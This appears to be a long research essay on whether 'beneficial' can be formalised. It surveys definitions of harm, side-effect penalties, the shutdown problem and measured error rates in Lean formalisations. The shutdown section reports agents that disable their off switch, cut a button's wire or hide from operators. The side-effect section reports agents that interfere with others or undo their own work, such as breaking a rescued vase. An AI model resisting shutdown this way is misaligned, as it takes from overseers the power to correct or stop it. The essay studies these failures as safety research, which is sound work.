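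*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a case where measuring harm against a default action works badly. A doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If prescribing the standard drug is the default, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero whatever happens to the patient. Richens and colleagues would answer that the right default for this question is no treatment.

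Beckers and colleagues replaced the default action with a default utility *d*, a level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect. An action *x* with outcome *o* harms someone if two conditions hold:

- *u*(*o*) < *d*; and
- for some alternative action *x*′ and some better outcome *o*′, doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′.

"Caused" here means that switching *x* to *x*′ would lead to *o*′, where other facts may be held as they actually were. In the golf club theft, Eve didn't steal the clubs. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice caused the loss. Refusing to give Bob a present fails the first condition, because *d* is the utility of having no clubs. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but may not harm one in Europe.

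The freedom to hold facts fixed creates a new counterexample. In a reply, Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot and imagine a rescue attempt, neither sniper shoots and the soldier lives. By the definition, the officer therefore harmed him, although the officer could not have saved him.

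Beckers and colleagues also define a stricter kind of harm, which requires that the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. That condition doesn't change the verdict here, because the soldier dies either way and the two outcomes are equally bad.

The verdict also depends on which options the model includes. In another of their cases, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car within 8 seconds unless it swerves. Its makers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a fence without alerting its driver, Bob, who is injured. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, since the collision would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the other car if he had been alerted. If the model includes that third option and assumes Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him. The formalism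 makes the disagreement between Bob and the manufacturer precise, but a court would still have to decide which model to use.

Definitions of harm seem to work best where the default and the correct outcome are both clear. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that helps an expert classify things. The default is the expert working without the software, and each case has a correct answer. Harm can occur only when the expert would have given that answer alone. The designers set a limit on average harm, and the method looks for software settings that stay below it.

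### Side effects

A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty for disruption.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × *d*(*s*; *s*′) from the agent's reward at every step. The current state is *s*, and *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison. Their measure, relative reachability, is

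*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*n*) Σ max{*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0},

where the sum covers all *n* states *x* of the environment. *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in state *x*, 0 if it can never get there, and smaller the more steps it needs. In words, the agent pays for making states harder to reach than they would be from the baseline.

A tiny example shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose an object on a conveyor belt can be in one of three states: on the belt, off the belt or gone. If the agent does nothing for a step, an object on the belt is gone for good. The agent can also lift the object off in one step or put it back in one step. Let reachability fall by a factor of 0.9 per step. From "on", the agent can reach "off" or "gone" with reachability 0.9. From "off", it can reach "on" with 0.9 and "gone" with 0.81. From "gone", it can't reach anything else. The penalties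 per step, before multiplying by β, are:

| Baseline | Object off the belt | Object gone |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state (on the belt) | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| What happens if the agent never acts (gone) | 0.06 | 0 |

The object could be a plate of sushi that a customer eats at the end of the belt. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent's penalty is ten times as large when the customer eats the sushi as when the agent takes the plate away, so the agent takes it away. Researchers call this interference because the agent stops others from changing things.

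The obvious repair is to compare the current state with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. This fixes the sushi case, but it fails if the object is a vase that breaks at the end of the belt and the agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. With β at 10 and 15 steps left, the penalty is 9.5 if the agent leaves the vase off the belt, but only about 0.3 if it puts the vase back and lets it break. The agent therefore collects its 50 and then destroys the vase, a case of offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own success.

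Krakovna and colleagues saw both interference and offsetting when they trained agents in small grid worlds with a sushi plate and a vase. They then used a baseline from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which compares each state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase. After that, leaving the vase alone is the same as doing nothing, so it brings no further penalty. With this stepwise baseline, relative reachability avoided both behaviours.

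Turner and colleagues proposed a more general penalty, attainable utility preservation:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*Q*ᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue the *i*-th of several auxiliary goals after its action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent receives a penalty for any action that greatly changes what it could achieve. The auxiliary goals can be chosen at random, and as few as five were enough in the experiments.

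*Technical Workshop Summary* (Krueger, 2019), a set of slides, lists four requirements for a measure of side effects, including no interference and no offsetting, then a fifth line with only dots and a question mark. According to the slides, relative reachability with the stepwise baseline "satisfies all the desiderata", though it might be impractical to compute.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Because the penalty includes future effects, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

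In a related but more alarming example, a car accelerates towards its destination and then needs no further action to keep moving. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. Driving into the pedestrian now counts as doing nothing, and braking probably counts as a side effect.

Closing the door and braking are both forms of offsetting, since the agent undoes something it set in motion. So the mistake was in the informal list of requirements, which said that agents shouldn't offset, and the formula met that requirement. Flo, who summarised the problem for the Alignment Newsletter, describes a trade-off in which offsetting is bad when it undoes the purpose of the task and good when it prevents unwanted delayed effects.

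One repair is to return to the baseline in which the agent never acts, and reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact rather than once for the rescue. The agent would then lose future reward if it broke the vase. This works in the conveyor example if the reward per step exceeds the penalty. However, engineers wanted a side-effect penalty because they expected to specify rewards incorrectly, and the repaired penalty works only if they specify part of the reward correctly. Defenders of the repair reply that the reward has to describe only what the agent should achieve, which is much easier than listing everything it should leave alone.

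Krakovna and colleagues also defined interference formally. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when it is scored only on the side-effect term and not on the task, some behaviour scores higher than the baseline behaviour. They proved that their own method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, meaning those without chance events, but they didn't prove it for other environments. They also assumed that someone would supply a suitable baseline, which can be hard. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so an agent that compares itself with doing nothing gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

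Their method also became less reliable when they approximated it to save computation. In a puzzle with three boxes, the approximate version caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without any penalty.

Recent work also examines how much weight to give the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts the weight while the system runs, using statistical methods that limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A limit on this rate is easier to check than a claim of low impact. But the method still needs a way to identify undesirable outcomes, and a low average rate offers little protection if a single one is catastrophic.

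### Shutdown

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, because otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown without penalty. An agent that hides from its operators to avoid shutdown can pursue every goal better than if they had turned it off, which counts as a gain.

Even with gains included, the simplest version failed, and Turner and colleagues' basic agent disabled its off switch in tests. Suppose the operators will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and that its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it at once seems to gain only one step of operation, and the penalty is 1. The true difference, between running indefinitely and shutting down, is 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on each later step relative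 to the one before. At Turner and colleagues' default value of 0.996, that is 250. They suggest using a model of the environment to look further ahead, which captures the missing penalty but requires a good model. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage changes that people want.

A more direct approach is to define what the agent should want regarding its switch. The usual aim, which Turner and colleagues take partly from a 2015 paper by Soares and others, is that an agent should accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. Utility indifference tries to achieve this with a compensating payment. The agent's utility is

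*U* = *U*(run) if nobody presses the button, and *U*(off) + *C* if somebody does,

where *C* is the difference between what the agent expects to get from running and what it expects to get from being off. For example, if a delivery robot expects 10 from running and 0 from being off, *C* is 10. It expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by guarding the button or by pressing it.

Unfortunately, the robot also gains nothing from having a button that works. It won't fix a loose wire if the repair would lose 0.1 in deliveries, and it will cut the wire if that would save 0.1. The formula made the robot indifferent to the button, as intended, but the designers also wanted it to keep the button working.

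Designers could add a reward for maintaining the shutdown button, but the agent might also change its own reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that one kind of agent stays corrigible, meaning open to correction, in a broad range of modelled universes. When several actions are equally good, this agent picks one that leaves its reward function untouched if it can. The proof also requires the universe to satisfy a constraint on utility preservation, and an engineer would have to check whether the real world satisfies it. In the real world, leaving something alone is often slightly worse for the agent than breaking it, so the two actions are not equally good and the agent's rule for choosing between them does not apply.

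In later work, Elliott Thornley asks whether ordinary agents could be neutral about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his 2024 result. An agent can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive, that they don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end. Together, the six assumptions imply that the agent acts on its preferences between the resulting gambles.

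Suppose an agent can press its shutdown button, which guarantees shutdown, prevent the button from being pressed, which guarantees that it keeps running, or leave the button alone, which gives a 50% chance of shutdown. If it values running at 10 and being off at 4, it expects 4 from pressing, 10 from preventing and 7 from leaving the button alone, so it prevents. If it values being off at 12 instead, it presses. It is neutral only when the two values are equal, and even then it would cut the button's wire if doing so gained it 0.1.

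Incomplete preferences are one possible solution. An agent with such preferences may prefer neither of two outcomes without considering them equally good, as someone might have no preference between two careers even if one of them paid slightly more. A saving of 0.1 then isn't enough to make the agent prefer one outcome. But the agent could swap a plan to keep running for a plan to shut down, and then swap that for a slightly worse plan to keep running, without objecting to either swap. It needs a further rule to stop it from wasting resources in this way.

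*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies shutdown as an assistance game in which the human's message includes an instruction about whether to shut down. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for a loss of another. If obeying the switch ranks above deliveries in this sense, no number of deliveries can justify disobedience. But in a simple version, the robot would test its switch all day and never deliver anything, as long as each test made obedience even slightly more likely. It would then fail the paper's own requirement that an agent pursue its objectives effectively when nobody is shutting it down.

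### Two ways to read the record

On a discouraging reading, formalisation is unreliable even for small ideas and competent authors. A one-line measure of side effects, tested in worlds with a few squares, looked satisfactory in early 2019 but had a serious counterexample by 2020. Several repairs also worked by leaving a judgement to the user, who has to supply the default action or default utility, the causal paths that count, or the meaning of "doing nothing". Beckers and colleagues say they have no general method for choosing the default. A definition with such blanks is harder to refute partly because it specifies less, and whoever fills them in can still make a specification error.

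A more hopeful interpretation is that people found the errors because the definitions were exact. The drowning soldier is a counterexample only because the definition states which facts one may hold fixed. If the definition had used the ordinary word "caused", its defenders could have replied that the officer didn't really cause the death. Without writing down the equations, it would also have been hard to notice that the thief and the shooter have the same causal structure.

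History only partly supports this second reading. Ben Bradley, a philosopher whom Beckers and colleagues quote, had already raised pre-emption and failing to help in 2012 as very serious problems for a definition written in English. Exactness seems to have mattered more for the later, subtler cases, though in all of them a person still had to recognise that the formal verdict was wrong.

These cases are good evidence for premise 2, but we can't estimate an error rate from them, because researchers rarely write papers about definitions that nobody has found fault with. The cases also mostly support premise 3, that confidence comes from people searching for flaws. Experiments in the sushi and vase worlds did expose bad behaviour, but researchers had built those worlds to test for failures they already suspected.

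Premise 4 is weaker. If an exact statement makes flaws easier to find, people who review an AI design without one lose that advantage. They could recover some of it by writing small definitions of harm or interference and checking where the design conflicts with them, even if nobody trusts the definitions enough to base a proof on them.

In the searches described here, one example was enough to refute a definition, because almost everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't take a customer's dinner or break a vase it has just rescued. A review of "beneficial" wouldn't have such broad agreement to rely on.

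## How often specifications are wrong where they can be checked

Nobody can measure how often formalisations of "beneficial" are wrong, because there is no agreed answer to compare them with. Formalisations of textbook mathematics exercises are easier to check, because mathematicians read the exercises in much the same way and can judge whether a formal version matches the original.

Mathematics should be close to the easiest case, because the informal statement is already almost exact and there is no world model to get wrong. Error rates from mathematics are therefore more likely to understate the difficulty of formalising benefit than to exaggerate it. However, people who translate hundreds of exercises have little at stake in any one of them, and they would presumably take more care over a statement that human survival depended on.

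### Exercises and competition problems

Most of the measurements come from Lean, a language for stating theorems and writing proofs that software can check. Researchers test AI theorem provers on sets of problems that people have translated into Lean. Two of the best known are miniF2F, with 488 competition problems, and ProofNet, with 371 undergraduate exercises.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, had experts compare the formal statements in miniF2F and ProofNet with the English originals. The experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the miniF2F statements and 38.5% of the ProofNet statements. Lean did not flag these errors because it accepts any well-formed statement, even one that means the wrong thing.

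*Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from miniF2F about an arithmetic series whose first five terms sum to 70. The formal version should sum *a* + *kd* for *k* from 0 to 4. Because a pair of brackets is missing, Lean sums only the *a*s and parses the condition as 5*a* + *kd* = 70, where *k* can be any number. The values *a* = 28 and *kd* = −70 satisfy this condition but have nothing to do with the series.

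In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) corrected over 300 of miniF2F's 488 formal statements, or more than 60%, whereas Chen and colleagues' experts had marked 16.4% as wrong. The two teams probably applied different standards. Ospanov and colleagues wanted each problem to be as hard as in the original competition, so they also repaired statements that were easier than the originals, for instance because they covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers.

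Zhao and colleagues show how much the results depend on the standard for accepting a statement. They rechecked 150 statements that Chen and colleagues' experts had accepted, and passed a statement only if a reader could see at a glance that it restated the English. Ninety-four passed. Another 36 meant the same as the English, but a reader would have to work out an argument to show it. Twelve relied on an assumption or a reading that the English didn't state, and eight were not equivalent to it.

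In one of the eight, the exercise is about two permutations (ways of rearranging some objects) that move no object in common. In the formal version, every object is moved by exactly one of them. The exercise also includes the assumption that performing both rearrangements leaves everything where it was. No two permutations can meet both formal conditions, so the formal theorem applies to nothing and is trivial to prove.

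The two problem sets together have 859 statements, and the experts rejected about 223. If the 150 were typical of the statements they accepted, the overall error rate under each standard is as follows.

| What counts as an error | Share of the 859 statements |
|---|---|
| Only what the experts marked | 26% |
| Also statements not equivalent to the English | 30% |
| Also unstated assumptions and readings | 36% |
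| Also statements equivalent only by an argument | 54% |

I put the most weight on the middle two rows. A statement still has the right meaning if it takes a long argument to show that it is equivalent, and Zhao and colleagues had some reason to choose a strict standard, since their own software applies it. But I still find it striking that at least one in 20 of the statements the experts passed contained an error of meaning, when the experts were looking for such errors and the exercises were short.

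### Research theorems under careful review

The people who translated those exercises may not have been very careful, but Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) clearly were in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. Over ten months they wrote Lean statements of the main results of 50 recent papers in a leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases and missing assumptions, and asked the papers' authors when a meaning was unclear. Then they had two of the strongest AI models of mid-2026 audit everything.

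The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalisations, or 22%. In seven other cases the mistake was in the published paper, which had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and so stated something false. For example, one theorem in effect bounds a positive number above by a multiple of log ℓ, but the paper omits the assumption that ℓ is at least 2. The theorem fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then zero and a positive number can't be at most zero.

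This gives a rough value for *c*, the confidence that a formal statement captures what its writers meant. After expert review but before the AI audits, 78% of the statements were right. The figure is 64% if the seven false theorems also count as errors, which seems fair because their writers didn't mean to claim something false.

These statements were also relatively easy to formalise. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers on a scale from 1 (Lean's mathematical library already has every definition the statement needs) to 5 (writing the definitions would be a major research project). Of the 50 they formalised, 36 were rated 1 and none was rated above 3. "Beneficial" would surely be rated 5. Even if a definition of benefit had only ten parts, each as easy to state as one of these theorems, an error rate of 22% per part would leave about an 8% chance (0.78¹⁰) that all ten were right, assuming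 errors in different parts are independent.

The team fixed every mistake that the audits found, and by early October nobody had found another since the statements went online in August. By then outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, mostly with AI provers, so they had many chances to notice one that was trivially easy or false. Several rounds of checking by different kinds of reviewer seem to have worked, at least for statements that can be compared with a published text.

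A larger collection, *Formal Conjectures*, needed many more corrections. It is a set of research problems in Lean, many of them unsolved, which Google DeepMind maintains with outside contributors. Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 formalised statements and 511 corrections, about one for every seven statements. This ratio only approximates an error rate, because a statement may need correcting more than once and nobody can count the errors that remain. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) also describes mandatory human review of every contribution, so these corrections were needed in addition to that review.

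### What proof attempts catch

If a formal statement requires too much, the proof fails and somebody will probably ask why. Requiring too little is more likely to go unnoticed, because it makes the proof easier.

Ospanov and colleagues found 16 statements in miniF2F that nobody could prove as written and 169 that were weaker than the original problem, 81 of them drastically so. One AI prover, Goedel-V2, proved 73 of those 81 in their weakened form but only 55 after correction. Failed proofs could have drawn attention to at most 16 of these 185 faulty statements, and successful proofs would have made many of the others look fine.

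Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, tested the opposite case with 20 faulty statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers solved none of them. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A faulty statement can therefore make a prover look worse or better than it is, and a set of statements with both kinds of fault can produce a score that looks reasonable.

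Ammanamanchi and colleagues also wrote software that searches Lean statements for common traps. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing anything by zero also gives 0. A formaliser who forgets these conventions can state a different theorem from the one they intended. The software reported 4,833 possible faults in 13 versions of five problem sets, with about 10,000 problems in all, and could prove that 398 of the faults were real. Many of the versions are slightly altered copies of one another, so neither number gives an error rate.

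The evidence from software verification is more encouraging. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a substantial share of the problems engineers found while attempting proofs were defects in the specifications. The team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel revised its specifications many times before they matched the behaviour it intended. One likely reason for the difference is that software engineers start with two descriptions of the same thing, the program and the specification. If the two conflict, the proof fails, whichever is wrong. A specification that is too weak would still go undetected if the program happened to meet it.

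### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave an AI system called Aristotle the Lean version of a problem by Paul Erdős that had been open for about 30 years. Aristotle solved the Lean version within hours. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it had exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the error until the AI found a trivial proof.

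The mathematicians closest to the problem describe it differently. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who writes up Erdős's problems on a website, said the Lean statement correctly formalised something Erdős had asked. Erdős posed a harder version of the problem in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and an easier one in two obscure problem collections the following year. Aristotle solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős meant the harder version and miswrote it, but found it odd that the 1996 paper didn't mention the easy solution. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

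The Lean statement also contained a translation error. *Formal Conjectures* mentions an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the error made no difference.

If Bloom and Tao are right, the important mistake was in the English statement, and a perfect formal translation would have preserved it. Whether it was a specification error depends on what Erdős meant, and he is no longer alive to ask. The case also shows why an easy success should make people suspect the statement. Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on *Formal Conjectures* to look for proofs and disproofs, and people who inspect the results mostly find faulty statements.

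### Whether people can read the rules

All these reviewers knew Lean and had an English text to compare with. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) studied whether people can work out what a formal specification allows. Its participants were 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, who were given a short introduction to signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when.

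Each participant then judged 30 examples from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each example showed a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team. The participant had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plan could obey them and still lose, or no plan could obey them. Participants earned money for correct answers.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to get 50%.

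Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but were usually wrong about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. The second kind of error is worse for safety, because a reviewer's job is to notice plans that follow the rules and end badly. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Rewriting the formulas in English or as a decision tree made no detectable difference, and familiarity with formal methods helped only moderately.

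Siu told MIT News (2023) that his team wasn't trying to predict how people would perform on real robots, and that even specialists don't train for this kind of checking. But he also said that the study's rules were no longer than a paragraph, far shorter than those for any real system.

I think software could have done the participants' job. Winning has an exact definition in this game, so a program could search for a plan that obeys the rules and loses. The result still matters for "beneficial", because a program searching for a system that meets the specification but isn't beneficial would need a second, correct definition of benefit. Without one, a person has to read the formula and imagine what might satisfy it, which is roughly what these participants did badly.

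Siu and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments, all with people who had some training. Students in a course on specification correctly answered 89% of questions on recognising symbols in a specification language called Z, 79% of those on following logical implications, and 63% of those on incomplete operations. In another set of studies, students and researchers translated between English and linear temporal logic, a close relative of the notation in the capture-the-flag game. They were fairly good at turning formulas into English but made many more mistakes turning English into formulas. Some left out or wrongly added the operators for "at some point" and "at all times". Such an error could turn "the reactor is always below its maximum temperature" into "the reactor is below its maximum temperature at least once".

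An older study found that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z didn't always reason logically about formal specifications. When a specification referred to real-world things, they tended to rely on what they already knew about those things. This may be the finding most relevant to formalising benefit, because a reviewer who sees a variable called "harm" may well give the word its everyday meaning, even if the formula defines it differently.

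### Specifications from language models

Autoformalisation, the machine translation of informal statements into a formal language, could make formal specifications much less work to write. Its measured accuracy depends heavily on who grades the translations.

The translation model Herald had a published accuracy of about 97% on miniF2F, as marked by another language model. When Ospanov and colleagues had human experts in Lean mark Herald's translations, its accuracy was 66%. A competing model, Kimina, scored over 98% with the automated judge and about 89% with the experts. Its expert score fell to about 76% when Ospanov and colleagues restored the original competition wording of the problems.

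Both models had 128 attempts at each problem. With only one attempt, the automated judge was mostly stricter than the experts, so it wasn't simply too lenient. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that more attempts give the judge more chances to hallucinate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad translations, and its mistakes are independent. If a model produces 128 bad translations of one problem, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or about 99.9%. Real mistakes are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Anyone who searches for a specification that an imperfect judge will approve has the same problem.

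Those models are from 2025. Newer ones are stronger, but their scores are hard to interpret. One set of 143 theorems from theoretical computer science includes a reference translation of each, and software tries to prove that a model's translation is equivalent to the reference. The best result reported with the set was 11.2%, for Claude Opus 5 with eight attempts per theorem. Zhao and colleagues explain that the software can't match two translations when each defines its own types of object, as most of the reference translations do. The low score is therefore partly due to the measure, because here too someone had to define "says the same thing" exactly, and the definition was too strict.

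Models can also look for errors, and their record as reviewers is mixed:

- The best model that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 judged correctly in 85.8% of cases whether a formal statement matched the English.
- Zhao and colleagues asked a smaller 2026 model for a direct verdict. It missed 27 of 150 statements that experts had rejected, and 75 of 206 under their own stricter standard. When they made the model compare the two texts piece by piece, it missed 46 of the 206 but wrongly rejected ten good ones.
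- On 45 examples that the researchers behind *Sage* (2026) had mostly chosen to be difficult, an automated check agreed with the majority of three human judges 71.1% of the time.
- GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors in a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, so a person would have to dismiss about three false alarms for each true one.

The audits of the *Annals* theorems used stronger models than any of these and caught mistakes that a team of specialists had missed. Nobody knows how many the audits missed, although the lack of later corrections is a good sign.

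Mathematics also makes the model's task easier by supplying a statement to translate. A programmer verifying a system must first decide what should be true of it. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a March 2026 essay by an experienced user of formal methods, looks at what happens when beginners leave that decision to a model. In one project, a file could be imported if the policy allowed unsigned files or if the file had a signature. The model wrote two properties to check: that an unsigned file could not be imported if the policy forbade unsigned files, and that a signed file could be imported.

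Both follow directly from the rule, so the check could never have found a problem with it. A useful property would cover something the rule doesn't settle by itself, such as whether a file can change after someone signs it. The author sees properties like these two in almost every AI-written specification, and couldn't get Claude to write a good property of a harder kind even with explicit instructions. Experts seem to get better results from the same tools. This is one practitioner's impression with no error rate, and the author warned that it might be out of date within months.

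### Where the errors entered

An error can enter through the property, the world model, the proof, or a mismatch between the running system and its mathematical model. Nearly everything measured here concerns the property. A theorem has no environment or hardware, and the capture-the-flag game came with a complete description of its small world, including the fact that the opponents never move. So these rates don't cover errors in a world model or differences between a model and a machine, which would add to the errors for a real AI system.

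Proofs did go wrong occasionally. A bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let one command report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three proofs claimed by the developers of an AI prover depended on it. A more common fault was that a problem file declared a statement to be an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, so a prover could "prove" the statement by citing it. This accounts for 199 of the 398 faults that Ammanamanchi and colleagues' software could confirm, all of them in one problem set. Simple rules, such as banning axioms from problem files, prevent it.

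There is no such simple remedy for errors in the property. *Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 corrected errors by their origin. In at least 83% of them, the English was clear and accurate but the formal version misstated it. In the rest, the English was incomplete or mistaken. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a mistaken source in a problem about the equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*. The problem gives the solutions as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1, this gives *x* = 2, *u* = 1 and *y* = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. The formula has *x* and *u* swapped. Switching them back gives *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, and both sides equal 16.

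Anyone can find that mistake by putting in numbers, because the equation shows what a solution must satisfy. Translation errors dominate in mathematics because the English statement is usually good enough to translate. The proportions would probably be very different for "beneficial". People formalising it would make translation errors at rates similar to those above, and they would also have to write the accurate English statement that mathematicians normally start with.

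## Trust from failed attempts to find flaws

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. He asks how someone who offers a precise definition of logical correctness, meant to match Rosser's vague feeling for it, intends to show that the two are the same.

Anyone who formalises "beneficial" will face the same question. According to premise 3 of the argument in the 2019 thread, the only good answer is that many competent people have looked for flaws and found none.

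### Proof as a social process

De Millo and two colleagues wanted to discourage computer scientists from trying to prove programs correct. Supporters of such proofs hoped to make programming more like mathematics, but the three argued that they misunderstood how mathematics works. A mathematician with a new proof first tells a colleague. If the colleague finds it interesting and believable, the mathematician writes it up, drafts circulate, referees read it and a journal publishes it. Readers then restate the result in their own terms, look for other proofs, generalise it and use it elsewhere. On this account, confidence in a theorem comes partly from its proof but mostly from what other people do with the result.

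In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results, so they exchanged proofs. At least one proof had to be wrong, and each group badly wanted to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. The dispute stayed deadlocked until a third group produced another proof, which supported the American result.

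That story fits the idea that belief comes from people rather than from the proof. It also casts some doubt on premise 3, because at least one of the two searches missed a real error, even though the searchers were specialists who knew that an error was probably there.

Long survival is even weaker evidence if nobody was looking for flaws. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignores. The ones that get attention are usually simple to state. Specifications of real software are "long and complex and peculiar", and the payroll of the French National Railroad alone needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A formal statement of "beneficial" would attract readers because of its importance, but it would probably be long and complex like the payroll specification, rather than simple to state like the four-colour theorem.

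The same paper raises what it calls a logical objection. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. This objection is nearly the same as premise 2 and predates the thread by forty years.

### The replies

Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, responded to a 1977 conference version of the paper in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He agreed that communication between mathematicians is essential, but said that researchers were actively exchanging program proofs and judging each other's methods. He thought the paper made program proofs seem unfit for communication only by depicting them all as long, ugly and boring.

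In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that the paper it responded to had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions, because it compared a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only naive supporters held. He admitted there were quite a few of them. After a 1988 article by Fetzer, the letter *Editorial Process Verification* made much the same complaint, denying that the purpose of verification is to give an absolute guarantee.

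Maurer's reply, also from 1979, is the most useful here. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) reports that he accepted the logical objection and said that a proof of correctness has one formal step and one informal step, neither valid without the other. He also expected people to treat verifiers like compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions), which people trust without reading their output.

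Maurer has turned out to be largely right about the formal step. By 2009, Asperti and colleagues could cite machine-checked proofs about optimising compilers, parts of operating systems and the four-colour theorem. In one case, software helped where the social process had not been enough. After three years, the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, believed the proof was correct but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales turned to formal methods and obtained a formal proof.

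None of this helps with the informal step. In *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019), Lipton looks back on the 1979 paper with mixed feelings and asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" That part of the paper has held up much better than its prediction that verification was bound to fail. A blogger who attended an event on the paper's legacy wrote in *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) that its points had held up. The blogger also noted that it wasn't really a debate, because both speakers and the moderator agreed, so the event did little to test those points.

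One reader of Lipton's essay commented that the question no longer matters. Researchers in formal methods now mostly want to find more bugs at a lower cost, and an incomplete specification is useful if it helps them do that. This is a good answer for ordinary software, but not for a proof that an AI system will be beneficial, because people would rely on that proof when deciding to switch on a powerful system.

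### What a failed search is worth

A simple model shows how much trust failed searches can create. Let *s* be the chance, before any review, that the formalisation is sound. If it has a flaw, let each reviewer find the flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others. After *n* reviewers have found nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ).

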